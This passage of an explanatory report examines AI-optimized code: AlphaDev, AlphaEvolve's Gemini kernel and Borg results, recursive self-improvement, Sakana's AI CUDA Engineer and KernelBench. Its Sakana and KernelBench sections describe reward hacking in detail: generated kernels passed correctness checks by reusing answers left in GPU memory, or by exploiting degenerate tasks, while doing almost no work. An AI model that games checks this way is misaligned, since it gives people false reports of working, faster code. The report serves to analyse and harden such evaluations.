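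Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. In Neri's tests, it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's routine, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri thinks it very likely that someone had written it before. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, an 18-instruction routine by Neri was slightly slower than AlphaDev's when run alone, while a 15-instruction one by Neri was slightly faster than AlphaDev's when used inside quicksort. The differences are small enough that test conditions can change which routine is faster.

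Ullrich and Hack's search uses no neural network and instead tracks what each partial program does to every possible order of the items. If two partial programs leave the same values in the same registers, the search needs to continue only one. It also drops any program that has lost an item, and favors programs that leave fewer different orders to sort.

| Items | AlphaDev | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|
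| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

The AlphaDev times are DeepMind's published figures for its TPUs, while Ullrich and Hack used what they call a standard notebook. Their fastest setting can discard some of the shortest programs. With safer settings, they found all 5,602 of the shortest three-item programs, counting only those that use the registers in a standard way. They also proved that the known four-item network is as short as possible, so AlphaDev could not have beaten it using the same types of instruction.

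All the shortest programs have 17 instructions, but when they were timed, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7. Even in code without branches, then, speed depends heavily on factors other than instruction count. Inside quicksort, the best program was 1.04x as fast as AlphaDev's.

A search that starts with the existing network also finds the saved instruction much more easily. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a simpler method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that help. It failed to find the shortest programs when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five items, and took 0.4 seconds for three. On the variable-length routines, AlphaDev found faster programs even when the simpler method had a good starting point.

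Soon after the paper came out, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had identified the same unnecessary instruction when prompted with the original code. The demonstration was informal, but it is consistent with the result for the simpler search, because GPT-4 only had to shorten a working program, while AlphaDev had to build one from scratch.

Processors also have vector instructions that directly compute the smaller or larger of two values. AlphaDev's game did not include these instructions, which offer larger gains. Ullrich and Hack's best three-item routine using them ran 1.27x as fast as their best one using conditional moves. For whole lists, Justine measured Google's vectorized quicksort at 1,155 megabytes per second, more than four times the speed of the simple quicksort.

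### Use in software and AI training

DeepMind's code was still in libc++ in May 2026. LLVM's sorting file uses the swap move once in the three-item routine and three times in the five-item one. The branch-free versions apply only to numbers sorted in ordinary ascending or descending order. libc++ still uses code with branches to sort other data, such as text.

AlphaDev also improved a hash function, which turns data such as a user name into a number used to find the related record. Mankowitz and Michi report that the new version is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and is available in Google's Abseil library. A Hacker News commenter who had worked on it said that it replaces two multiplications with one multiplication and a rotation of the bits. A hash function has no single right answer, so checking it takes more judgment than checking a sort. According to the commenter, the new function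 "almost passed" a standard set of quality tests and spread real data well enough that the team tried it in production, and they kept it.

Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call the sorting routines trillions of times a day, but the total time saved is modest. On Skylake, the five-item routine saves about 24 nanoseconds per call, so a trillion calls save less than seven hours on one processor core. At ten trillion calls a day, the routine would free up about three cores.

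Almost none of the time spent training AI models is spent in these routines. Training runs mostly on GPUs, while libc++'s sort function runs on CPUs. None of the time in Ivanov and colleagues' BERT profile went to sorting. Mixture-of-experts models sort tokens, but normally with GPU kernels. CPUs may do some sorting while preparing data, but Mankowitz and colleagues give no figure for its share of training. If it took as much as 1% of a training run, making it 1.7% faster would shorten the run by 0.017%.

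## AlphaEvolve on Google's training kernels

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time spent training AI models. Google used AlphaEvolve to tune one of the matrix multiplication kernels that train its Gemini language models. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of the training time.

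### The rule that picks tile sizes

Google trains Gemini on TPUs, its own AI chips. Its engineers write custom kernels for them in Pallas, an extension of the numerical library JAX. The kernel in this experiment cuts the matrices into blocks, called tiles, that fit in the chip's fast memory. Before the kernel runs, a person or a program has to choose the tile size in three dimensions: the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, and the dimension they share.

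The best size depends on the shape of the matrices. Suppose the first matrix has 1,100 rows and the kernel fills up the last tile with zeros when the rows run out. Larger tiles make better use of each byte loaded, but they can waste more arithmetic on the padding:

| Tile side | Operations per byte loaded | Rows after padding | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 1,152 | 5% |
| 256 | 128 | 1,280 | 16% |
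| 512 | 256 | 1,536 | 40% |

With 1,024 rows, all three sizes fit without padding. The choice of size also depends on the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighbouring operations need, the operations fused into the kernel, and details of the compiler.

An autotuner can choose the tile size by timing many options for a given shape and keeping the fastest. If each of the tile's three sides can take four values, each shape needs 64 timings, and a researcher who changes the model's dimensions has to wait for another round. The alternative is a rule, a program that takes the shape as input and returns tile sizes immediately. A good rule also works for shapes that nobody has timed, but writing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of both the kernel and the chip.

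AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule using its usual loop, in which language models proposed changes and the score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team automatically collected the shapes that the kernel's users were working with and gave AlphaEvolve half of them to search on.

The other half of the shapes served as a held-out test. Without this test, a rule that just listed the best tiles for each shape in the search set could have scored well but been useless for other shapes. But Novikov and colleagues don't report separate speedups for the two halves. Both halves also came from the same users, so the test could not show how well the rule would work on later models or chips.

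### Why the rule cannot produce wrong answers

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and tile sizes only affect how the kernel groups the terms. With tiles of length 4, the kernel computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ in one pass. With tiles of length 2, it computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, keeps the running total, and adds a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ later. Both versions do the same four multiplications, and their totals agree except for small rounding differences.

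AlphaEvolve could not change the code that multiplies and adds. A bad tile rule could slow the kernel or produce tiles too large for the chip's memory, but a timing run would reveal either problem. This restriction also prevented an easy form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. A system that writes the whole kernel might get a good time by skipping part of the calculation, which a tile rule cannot do.

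The tiling result is unrelated to the 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices, although people often confuse them. DeepMind announced both on the same day. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues described the tiling work as dividing a large multiplication into "more manageable subproblems", which also fairly describes Strassen's method.

A better tile size saves time by reducing data movement or the arithmetic wasted on padding. Tiling doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed, which is 64 for two 4-by-4 matrices with any tile size.

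### Working back from the 1%

By Amdahl's law, the saving in the whole training run is f × (1 − 1/s), where f is the kernel's share of the old training time and s is its speedup. Google reported the saving and the speedup, so the law gives the share:

f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/s).

The answer depends slightly on what "23% speedup" means:

| Meaning of 23% | Kernel's new running time | Kernel's share of training time |
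|---|---|---|
| 1.23x as fast | 81.3% of the old time | 5.3% |
| 23% less time (1.30x) | 77% of the old time | 4.3% |

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have saved only 4.3% or 5.3% of Gemini's training time, and AlphaEvolve's rule saved about a fifth of that.

These shares are rough. The 1% is rounded, and if the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could have been between about 2% and 8%. The 23% is an average over the shapes in Google's collection, and the shapes that take up most of Gemini's training time may have gained more or less. If the kernel overlapped with communication between chips, a faster kernel would shorten the run by less than Amdahl's law predicts.

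A share of about 5% of training time is small for matrix multiplication, which takes about 70% of execution time in Llama-3 405B. This is probably because XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, generates the code for most matrix products, and engineers write Pallas kernels only where they expect them to be faster. Novikov and colleagues don't identify which products this kernel handles. If a 1.23x speedup had applied to 70% of training time, it would have saved 13% of the total.

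A 1% saving is still worth having on an expensive run. For a hypothetical run of 90 days, it comes to about 22 hours.

The saving in engineering time may matter more than the speedup. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments. (In the announcement, they wrote "weeks" instead of "months".) They don't give the number of engineers or the amount of TPU time, and it isn't clear whether the days include setting up the search. But the best tile sizes keep changing with new chips and models, and a method that takes days can be repeated for each.

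### Attention, scheduling and circuits

AlphaEvolve also worked on three other parts of Google's computing systems, including FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel for attention. It directly edited the intermediate code that the XLA compiler generates, which engineers normally read only for debugging. This made the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

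These gains are for one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs for inference, or using a trained model to produce answers. They are not part of the 1% saving in training. If both percentages are speedups, the combined code became between 1.15x and 1.32x as fast, depending on how much of its time the kernel took. Novikov and colleagues don't give a figure for the whole model, and they describe using such changes in compilers as a future possibility.

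Editing this code could easily break it, unlike changing the tile size. The team compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule affects far more machines. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, has to avoid filling up a machine's memory while many of its processors are still free, because no other job can then use those processors. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

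−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

For example, suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free cores and 16 free gigabytes scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A second machine with 20 free cores and 16 free gigabytes scores −(0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, the job would have left 18 free cores with only 8 gigabytes of free memory.

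The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already confirmed can run the job, so it can't send a job to a machine without room for it. AlphaEvolve searched for the rule using a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the team tested the result on recent workloads not used in the search. Google then deployed the rule across all its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It had been running for more than a year by May 2025.

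This is the best-supported of AlphaEvolve's infrastructure results, because Google measured it after deployment and published the rule. It may also be the largest. If processor time and TPU time were interchangeable, Gemini's training would have to use 70% of Google's computing for its 1% saving to match this one.

The weakest result is a change to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit's design, and TPU designers confirmed that it still worked correctly. Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the synthesis tools that later turn such a design into logic gates found the same simplification independently, so the finished chip would probably have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues present the result as evidence that AlphaEvolve can find such improvements early in the design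 process. They don't report how much area or power the change saved.

### Missing baselines and failures

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis found the infrastructure results impressive but wrote that Google had given too little information to evaluate them in depth. He added that judging them reliably would also take more expertise in these areas. Davis also asked how much human time and computing each result had taken, and how many attempts with different settings, for failures as well as successes. The team had published the 13 mathematical problems where AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, but not the more than 37 where it didn't.

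Novikov and colleagues describe four successful engineering projects but do not list any kernels, rules or circuits that AlphaEvolve failed to improve. If Google tried one kernel and gained 1%, another attempt might well gain about as much, but it would probably gain less if Google tried fifty and reported the best.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem for the Gemini kernel. Google compared AlphaEvolve's rule with one its experts had written, but the paper doesn't include either rule, the kernel or the list of shapes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the new rule is unusually good or the old one was unusually poor. Timing every allowed tile size for each shape would have helped, because no rule can do better than the fastest of them. Without those timings, it is also unclear how much of the 23% speedup an ordinary autotuner would have found. Google's use of the rule in production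 is some evidence that the gain is real, since the company would have little reason to keep a rule that slowed its own training.

AlphaEvolve's results on other software, where the baselines are public, vary a lot. In *Magellan*, a talk at a meeting of LLVM developers, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) described using AlphaEvolve to write rules for the LLVM compiler. One rule decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which can make a program larger or smaller. After a day and a half of search, AlphaEvolve had a rule that beat a human-developed one by 5.23% at reducing program size. The new rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the human-developed one.

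AlphaEvolve did less well when the goal was speed. Its first rule for copying functions made the test program 33% slower, and its final one made it 0.2% slower, which Chen and colleagues call on par with the manual rules. Its rule for assigning values to registers went from 0.55% slower to 0.15% slower. LLVM's developers have tuned these rules for many years, so there may have been little left to gain. Speed is also harder to measure than size. Chen and colleagues regard how well AlphaEvolve can ultimately perform as an open question.

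AlphaEvolve achieved much larger speedups on encryption code for TPUs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) starts from two existing code libraries for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it:

| Operation | Starting library | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (TFHE) | jaxite | 10 | 4 | 2.5x |
| Rotation (CKKS) | CROSS | 4.85 | 3.71 | 1.3x |
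| Multiplication (CKKS) | CROSS | 6.34 | 5.36 | 1.18x |

AlphaEvolve was prompted to improve scheduling and data layout rather than find new algorithms, so this work resembles the tiling experiment. One step took 9.4 of the bootstrap's original 10 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve cut that step to 3.5 milliseconds, and because the step took up most of the bootstrap's time, almost all of the speedup carried over to the whole operation. The Gemini kernel sped up less and accounted for a far smaller share of the total time.

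Outsiders can now run such comparisons. When Davis wrote the review, nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, although an open-source imitation had just appeared. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced in July 2026 that it was available to all Google Cloud customers. Customers can test the system on new problems, but they can't check the original Gemini result because it still depends on Google's private code.

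### Results reported in 2026

In a progress report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed several newer results from inside Google:

- Engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the next generation of TPUs.
- In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months.
- It reduced the amount of extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage for each request by 20%.
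- It suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.

The compiler result probably comes from the LLVM work, in which Chen and colleagues reported an average size reduction of 8.79% across more than ten Google applications. None of the four results includes a figure for training time.

The same report includes larger gains from Google Cloud customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its models of atomic forces train and run about four times as fast. Substrate, a semiconductor company, reported a "multi-fold" speedup in its chip-manufacturing simulations.

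These figures are hard to compare with the 1% for Gemini. The report doesn't describe the customers' original code, and a program that few specialists have worked on usually has more room for improvement than Gemini's training software. Klarna's model became more accurate, which a faster kernel alone would not cause, so AlphaEvolve probably also changed the model or its training method.

The progress report gives no new figure for Gemini's training, and Google Cloud still advertises AlphaEvolve with the original 23% and 1%. Google has since reported much larger gains on individual kernels from another system, MaxKernel, where AI agents write TPU kernels using compiler feedback. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports an average speedup of 2.32x over human-written versions of eight production kernels. If the Gemini kernel took 5.3% of training time, that speedup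 would have saved 3% of the total instead of 1%.

### A model that speeds up its own training

Versions of Gemini proposed changes to the tile rule, and Google now uses the rule to train Gemini. Some people see this as the start of recursive self-improvement, in which a better model finds ways to train the next model faster, and the next model finds still more.

Some evidence supports each part of the loop. AlphaEvolve did better with a mix of stronger and weaker models than with a single small one, so better models should improve its searches. Faster training lets Google train a better model with the same chips. Engineers who no longer spend months on tile sizes can also work on other improvements.

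Google's leaders have become more explicit about recursive self-improvement. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. In November 2026 the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited it for Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here covers AI help with designing, training and debugging new models, which is much broader than tuning kernels.

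The tile rule can also be seen as ordinary tuning, since engineers have long tuned block sizes by hand and autotuners do it without a language model. Software has also sped up its own production before. Compiler developers often use a compiler to compile its next version, so a change that makes it produce faster code also makes the compiler itself run faster. This doesn't lead to runaway progress, because a faster compiler is no better at inventing new optimizations.

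The disagreement is about how much each gain helps to produce the next one. Suppose every gain in training speed leads to a further gain r times as large. A first gain of 1% then grows to about

1% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1% / (1 − r),

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.1, the total is about 1.1%. If r is 0.5, it is 2%. The loop keeps going under its own power only if r is at least 1, which would mean that training 1% faster leads to another speedup of 1% or more. The Gemini experiment is a single step, so it can't show what r is. It would take a series of such steps, made with successively better models, to estimate it.

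Speedups of 1% also add up slowly. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 of them, if they combined fully, since 1.01^70 is about 2. That would take nearly six years at one a month, or about 16 months at one a week.

Speedups of 1% would not all combine, because many would shorten the same part of the running time. The Gemini kernel could have supplied only about five such speedups before its running time reached zero, so most would have to come from other parts of the program. Better code also can't push the chips past their peak speed, which limited the possible speedup in the *Deep Ignorance* training run to about 1.4x, or 34 successive speedups of 1%. A larger gain would take new algorithms, lower precision or better chips.

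AI systems can work on all of those too, so the limits on kernel tuning don't rule out a wider loop of self-improvement. But Kavukcuoglu has acknowledged that DeepMind is still far from a complete loop, in which AI would develop successive models without human help, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. AI agents already control part of the computing power the lab uses to develop new versions of Gemini. Google has not disclosed how large that part is, or how much of the recent models' improvement came from automated research.

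## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and its withdrawn speedups

The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced on February 20, 2025, wrote whole GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. It had much more freedom than AlphaEvolve, which could change only the tile sizes when it tuned the Gemini kernel and so could not produce wrong answers. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes Sakana's claim that some of its system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own. Two days after the announcement, Sakana apologized because some kernels had passed the correctness check without computing the answer.

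### From PyTorch to CUDA in four stages

PyTorch users describe an operation in a few lines of Python, and PyTorch calls ready-made kernels to carry it out. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe how their system turned such code into a new kernel:

1. A language model rewrote the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the network's weights as inputs.
2. A language model translated that function into CUDA. The system compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's and sent a summary of any error back to the model, for up to ten attempts.
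3. An evolutionary search, similar to AlphaEvolve's, tried to make the kernel faster. Several language models proposed four kernels per round for ten rounds. Their prompts included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest.
4. The system stored successful kernels in an archive and showed the models the most relevant ones when they worked on a new task.

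The team ran the system on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, which range from single operations to whole networks. Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues highlighted a 381x speedup for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image separately, and a 147x speedup for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

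The tests covered only the forward pass, in which a network computes its outputs, and not the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in training. Even so, a TechCrunch article, reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, described the claim as a speedup of up to 100x for training certain models.

### Outside users re-run the kernels

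Sakana had published its kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them. Within a day or so, a user on X reported that the triangular kernel, supposedly about 150 times as fast as PyTorch, was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. He also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and check.

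The user who exposed the problem, main_horse, found that a kernel could pass the correctness check by using an answer that PyTorch had left in memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists this among the common exploits in generated kernels.

The fault arises because PyTorch reuses GPU memory without erasing it. The triangular product shows how this can happen:

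1. The test program runs the PyTorch version, which multiplies the two matrices and stores the result in one block of memory. It then copies the result to a second block, setting everything above the diagonal to zero, and keeps that copy as the reference answer.
2. PyTorch no longer needs the first block, so it marks the block as free but leaves the numbers in place. The product of two lower triangular matrices already has zeros above the diagonal, so those numbers are the right answer.
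3. The new kernel asks for memory for its output. The output is the same size, so PyTorch may supply the first block again.
4. The kernel writes little or nothing to that block.
5. The test program compares the block with the reference answer, finds that they match, and accepts the kernel. Its running time is very short because it did almost no work.

Running the new kernel before PyTorch would reveal this fault, as would filling the output memory with wrong values before the kernel runs. Testing more inputs might not, because if PyTorch runs first each time, it leaves the right answer in memory for every new input.

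The search also made the fault more damaging. A kernel that skips its work by accident looks extremely fast, so the system would show it to the models as the best example to build on. The archive could then spread the same shortcut to other tasks, even if no model intended to cheat.

### Checking the claim against the chip's limits

People disagreed about how much blame Sakana deserved. Shane Gu criticized the company for announcing the results without basic checks, in a post collected on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of Japanese reactions. Another commenter argued that such a fault could be found only after the fact.

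The claimed speeds should have raised suspicion even before anyone knew about the memory fault. A kernel can't run faster than the chip can do the necessary arithmetic or move the necessary data. Sakana used NVIDIA's H100, which Hazy Research (2024) says peaks at 989 trillion operations per second for half-precision matrix products on the Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion for everything else. The chip's main memory moves about 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

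Suppose the two triangular matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and contain 32-bit numbers. An ordinary matrix product takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion. If PyTorch reaches 80% of the chip's ordinary peak, the product takes 2.9 milliseconds. A kernel 147 times as fast would have to finish in 0.019 milliseconds.

A kernel designed for triangular matrices can skip the multiplications by zero, which leaves one-sixth of the arithmetic, about 23 billion operations. It still has to read the nonzero half of each input and write the whole output, which moves 134 megabytes:

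| | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Minimum for the arithmetic, without Tensor Cores | 0.38 |
| Minimum for moving the data | 0.040 |
| Minimum for the arithmetic, with half-precision Tensor Cores | 0.023 |
| Time implied by the 147x claim | 0.019 |

The claimed kernel would have been about 20 times faster than the chip's ordinary arithmetic allows. Even using the Tensor Cores, it could not have achieved the implied time, because moving the data alone takes twice that long. The kernel expert Tri Dao reportedly made a similar comparison and put Sakana's results about 30 times above the theoretical maximum.

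A kernel limited to ordinary arithmetic could have been 147 times as fast as the PyTorch baseline only if the baseline took at least 56 milliseconds, about 20 times longer than expected.

The same reasoning applies to the 381x claim. Instance normalization is normally memory-bound, and any version has to read its input and write its output at least once. If the data are too large for the cache, a 381x speedup is possible only if PyTorch was using less than 0.3% of the memory bandwidth, or about 9 of the chip's 3,350 gigabytes per second.

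KernelBench now recommends this kind of check. In its example, an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers by the ordinary method. It advises users to treat any faster result as an error and to be suspicious of one very close to the limit.

In the paper, Lange and colleagues also gave two reasons to doubt a large gain on matrix products. These kernels were hard to improve because PyTorch already uses highly optimized code for them, and the language models often struggled to use the Tensor Cores.

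### The apology and the 1.52x median

On February 22, Sakana said on X that the system had found a way to "cheat" by exploiting memory in the evaluation code, and had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," and said it had already made its tests more robust and would revise the paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, summarizing a Nikkei Asia report, Ha expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or about 1.1x to 2x.

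One version of the paper reports a median speedup of 1.52x on 186 of the 250 tasks. This figure predates the correction, since the original project page gives it alongside the 381x and 147x claims. An amended copy of the paper, still dated February 20, acknowledges the memory fault but repeats the 1.52x. Its other results are far below those claims. Lange and colleagues show a 4.1x speedup on instance normalization. For the triangular product, the best kernel ranged from 0.44x to 4.4x depending on the search settings. The first translation, before any optimization, ran at 0.36x, which means it took almost three times as long as PyTorch, close to what the outside user had measured.

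Correcting one speedup from 381x to 4.1x doesn't change the median of 1.52x, because both values are above it. But that median covers only the tasks where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The median for all 250 tasks was 1.34x, and both medians include tasks that Sakana later judged to be flawed.

### The September revision

Sakana published its revision in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The results come from a new version of the system with newer language models, so they are not simply corrected timings of the February kernels. Sakana has since replaced the original announcement with the paper's abstract.

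The new system initially averaged 3.13x on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. After the team removed nearly 90 flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49x. This is close to the earlier 1.52x only by coincidence, because the earlier figure was a median over February's successes.

Two of the removed tasks show how a kernel can get a huge speedup without using the memory fault. One averages its data down to a single number and then applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A single number's share is always 1, so the output is the same for every input. The winning kernel wrote that constant and got a speedup of 124x. Its code still contained the loops for the earlier calculation but never used their result, and a compiler normally deletes such loops. The kernel's answer was correct, but the task was useless as a test of fast code.

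The other task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which only scales each row. The PyTorch version built the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and performed an ordinary matrix product. The new kernel scaled the rows directly and ran 51 times as fast. That is within the chip's limits, which allow a speedup of about 70x over the PyTorch version for matrices of side 4,096. The gain was real, but a PyTorch user could have gotten most of it by changing one line of code.

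For its new benchmark, robust-kbench, Sakana added several checks:

- It rejects tasks whose outputs are close to zero, barely vary or hardly depend on the input. A language model also looks for wasteful baselines.
- A kernel has to match PyTorch to within a tolerance of 0.00001 for several input sizes, starting weights and random seeds.
- The timings in the paper average 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs, and users can choose among three timing methods.

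Language models also screen each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before it runs on a GPU. This screening was 73% to 82% accurate on small test sets of kernels, and in forward-pass tasks it raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. It saves GPU time, but the final decision still depends on running the kernel. Sakana AI's *robust-kbench* warns that models may find new ways to cheat and advises users to have human experts check any large speedup.

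The paper compares the new kernels with ordinary PyTorch, which runs operations one at a time, and with PyTorch's compiler, which can fuse them first. These are some of the results on an H100:

| Task | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over PyTorch's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama normalization | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| ResNet block (image recognition) | 2.49x | 2.59x |
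| Llama feedforward block | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| Digit classifier, error calculation | 0.91x | 24.87x |
| Digit classifier, linear layer, backward pass | 1.19x | 1.84x |

The two largest speedups disappear when the baseline changes. The layer normalization kernel ran 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but more than five times slower than the PyTorch compiler's version. The kernel for the digit classifier's error calculation was faster than the compiler's version but slower than ordinary PyTorch. Against the faster PyTorch version for each task, the median speedup across all 12 tasks was about 1.2x, and three of the new kernels were slower.

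The new kernel was no faster than ordinary PyTorch on the Llama feedforward block, which is the most relevant task for training language models because it consists mainly of large matrix products. The four backward-pass kernels ran at 0.97 to 1.20 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch, and Lange and colleagues found them much harder to improve than forward-pass kernels.

Some of the gains also depended on input size. The search had timed each kernel on a single configuration. When the team tried other sizes, the layer normalization kernel and one of the digit classifier's kernels lost speed relative to PyTorch, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage.

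## KernelBench and its stricter re-measurement

Sakana tested its kernels on KernelBench, a public benchmark, and later discarded nearly 90 of the 200 simpler tasks as flawed. Many other studies of AI-written kernels report scores on the same tasks, so the flaws affect more than Sakana's results. In July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford re-measured seven language models with a faster baseline and harder correctness tests. The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were on average slower than ordinary PyTorch code.

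### Tasks and scoring

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks. In each one, a language model receives working PyTorch code and the exact size of its inputs, and must write a faster replacement.

| Level | Tasks | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One operation | A matrix product |
| 2 | 100 | Several operations in a row | A convolution, then adding constants, then ReLU |
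| 3 | 50 | A whole network | AlexNet, an early image-recognition network |

Level 1 is hard because PyTorch already calls expert-written kernels for single operations. Level 2 offers more room for speedup because a new kernel can fuse several operations.

To check a kernel, the benchmark runs it and the PyTorch code on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing a small difference for rounding. It then times each version 100 times and divides one average by the other. Ouyang and colleagues also tried 100 sets of inputs on a sample of 100 kernels, and each kernel either passed every test or failed every test. This is good evidence that five sets catch accidental mistakes, but weaker evidence that they catch shortcuts, because 100 random inputs of the same kind can all share the property that a shortcut relies on.

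The benchmark's main score is called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p) / (all tasks).

Suppose a model attempts four tasks and writes one wrong kernel and three correct ones, with speedups of 2x, 1.2x and 0.5x. Its fast_0 is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_1.5 is 25%. The score measures how often a model writes a correct kernel that exceeds a given speedup, but not its typical speedup, so later studies often add an average. This is usually the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root, so speedups of 2x and 0.5x average to 1x.

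### Early results and METR's agents

The first results, from early 2025, were poor. With one attempt per task, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, beat PyTorch on 12% of tasks at Level 1, 36% at Level 2 and 2% at Level 3, and just under 20% overall. OpenAI's o1 reached 16%. For most models, more than 70% of the kernels failed to run or gave wrong answers, and at Levels 1 and 3 the median correct kernel was slower than PyTorch.

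Feedback helped a great deal even then. Ouyang and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 revise its kernels over ten turns and showed it the errors and a breakdown of the running time, which raised its success rate to 43%, 72% and 18% at the three levels.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a more persistent agent the same month (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). The agent ran eight attempts at a time, each starting from the original code or an earlier attempt, chosen according to speed. Most models got 300 attempts per task. METR also removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

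With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent achieved an average speedup of 1.81x. Taking the best kernel from any model for each task raised the average to 2.01x, compared with 1.05x for the best kernels from the original KernelBench experiments. METR estimated that optimizing a task with o3-mini paid for itself if the code then ran for more than 27 hours on an H100.

METR inspected the results by hand and removed one implausibly fast kernel. It had probably read its answer from leftover memory, the same fault that invalidated Sakana's claims. METR published this six days before Sakana's announcement.

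The 1.81x depends on a scoring rule. When every attempt at a task was slower than PyTorch, METR counted the task as 1x because a user could keep the old code. This is reasonable, but it means the average can never fall below 1x. Suppose a model gets 1.3x on half the tasks and 0.6x on the other half. Its geometric mean is 0.88x without the rule and 1.14x with it.

METR listed other reasons for caution:

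- The starting code was simple PyTorch, which is much easier to beat than the tuned kernels that large AI companies use.
- Every task ran on one GPU with fixed input sizes, and none included the backward pass of training.
- The check accepted any output within 0.01 of the right one, while real users might need tighter limits or have to test the whole model.
- Nobody had given human engineers the same tasks, so there was no human score to compare with.

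METR thought agents could help small projects that could never afford a specialist, but said the results did not show that agents could automate kernel engineering.

### Larger inputs and repaired tasks

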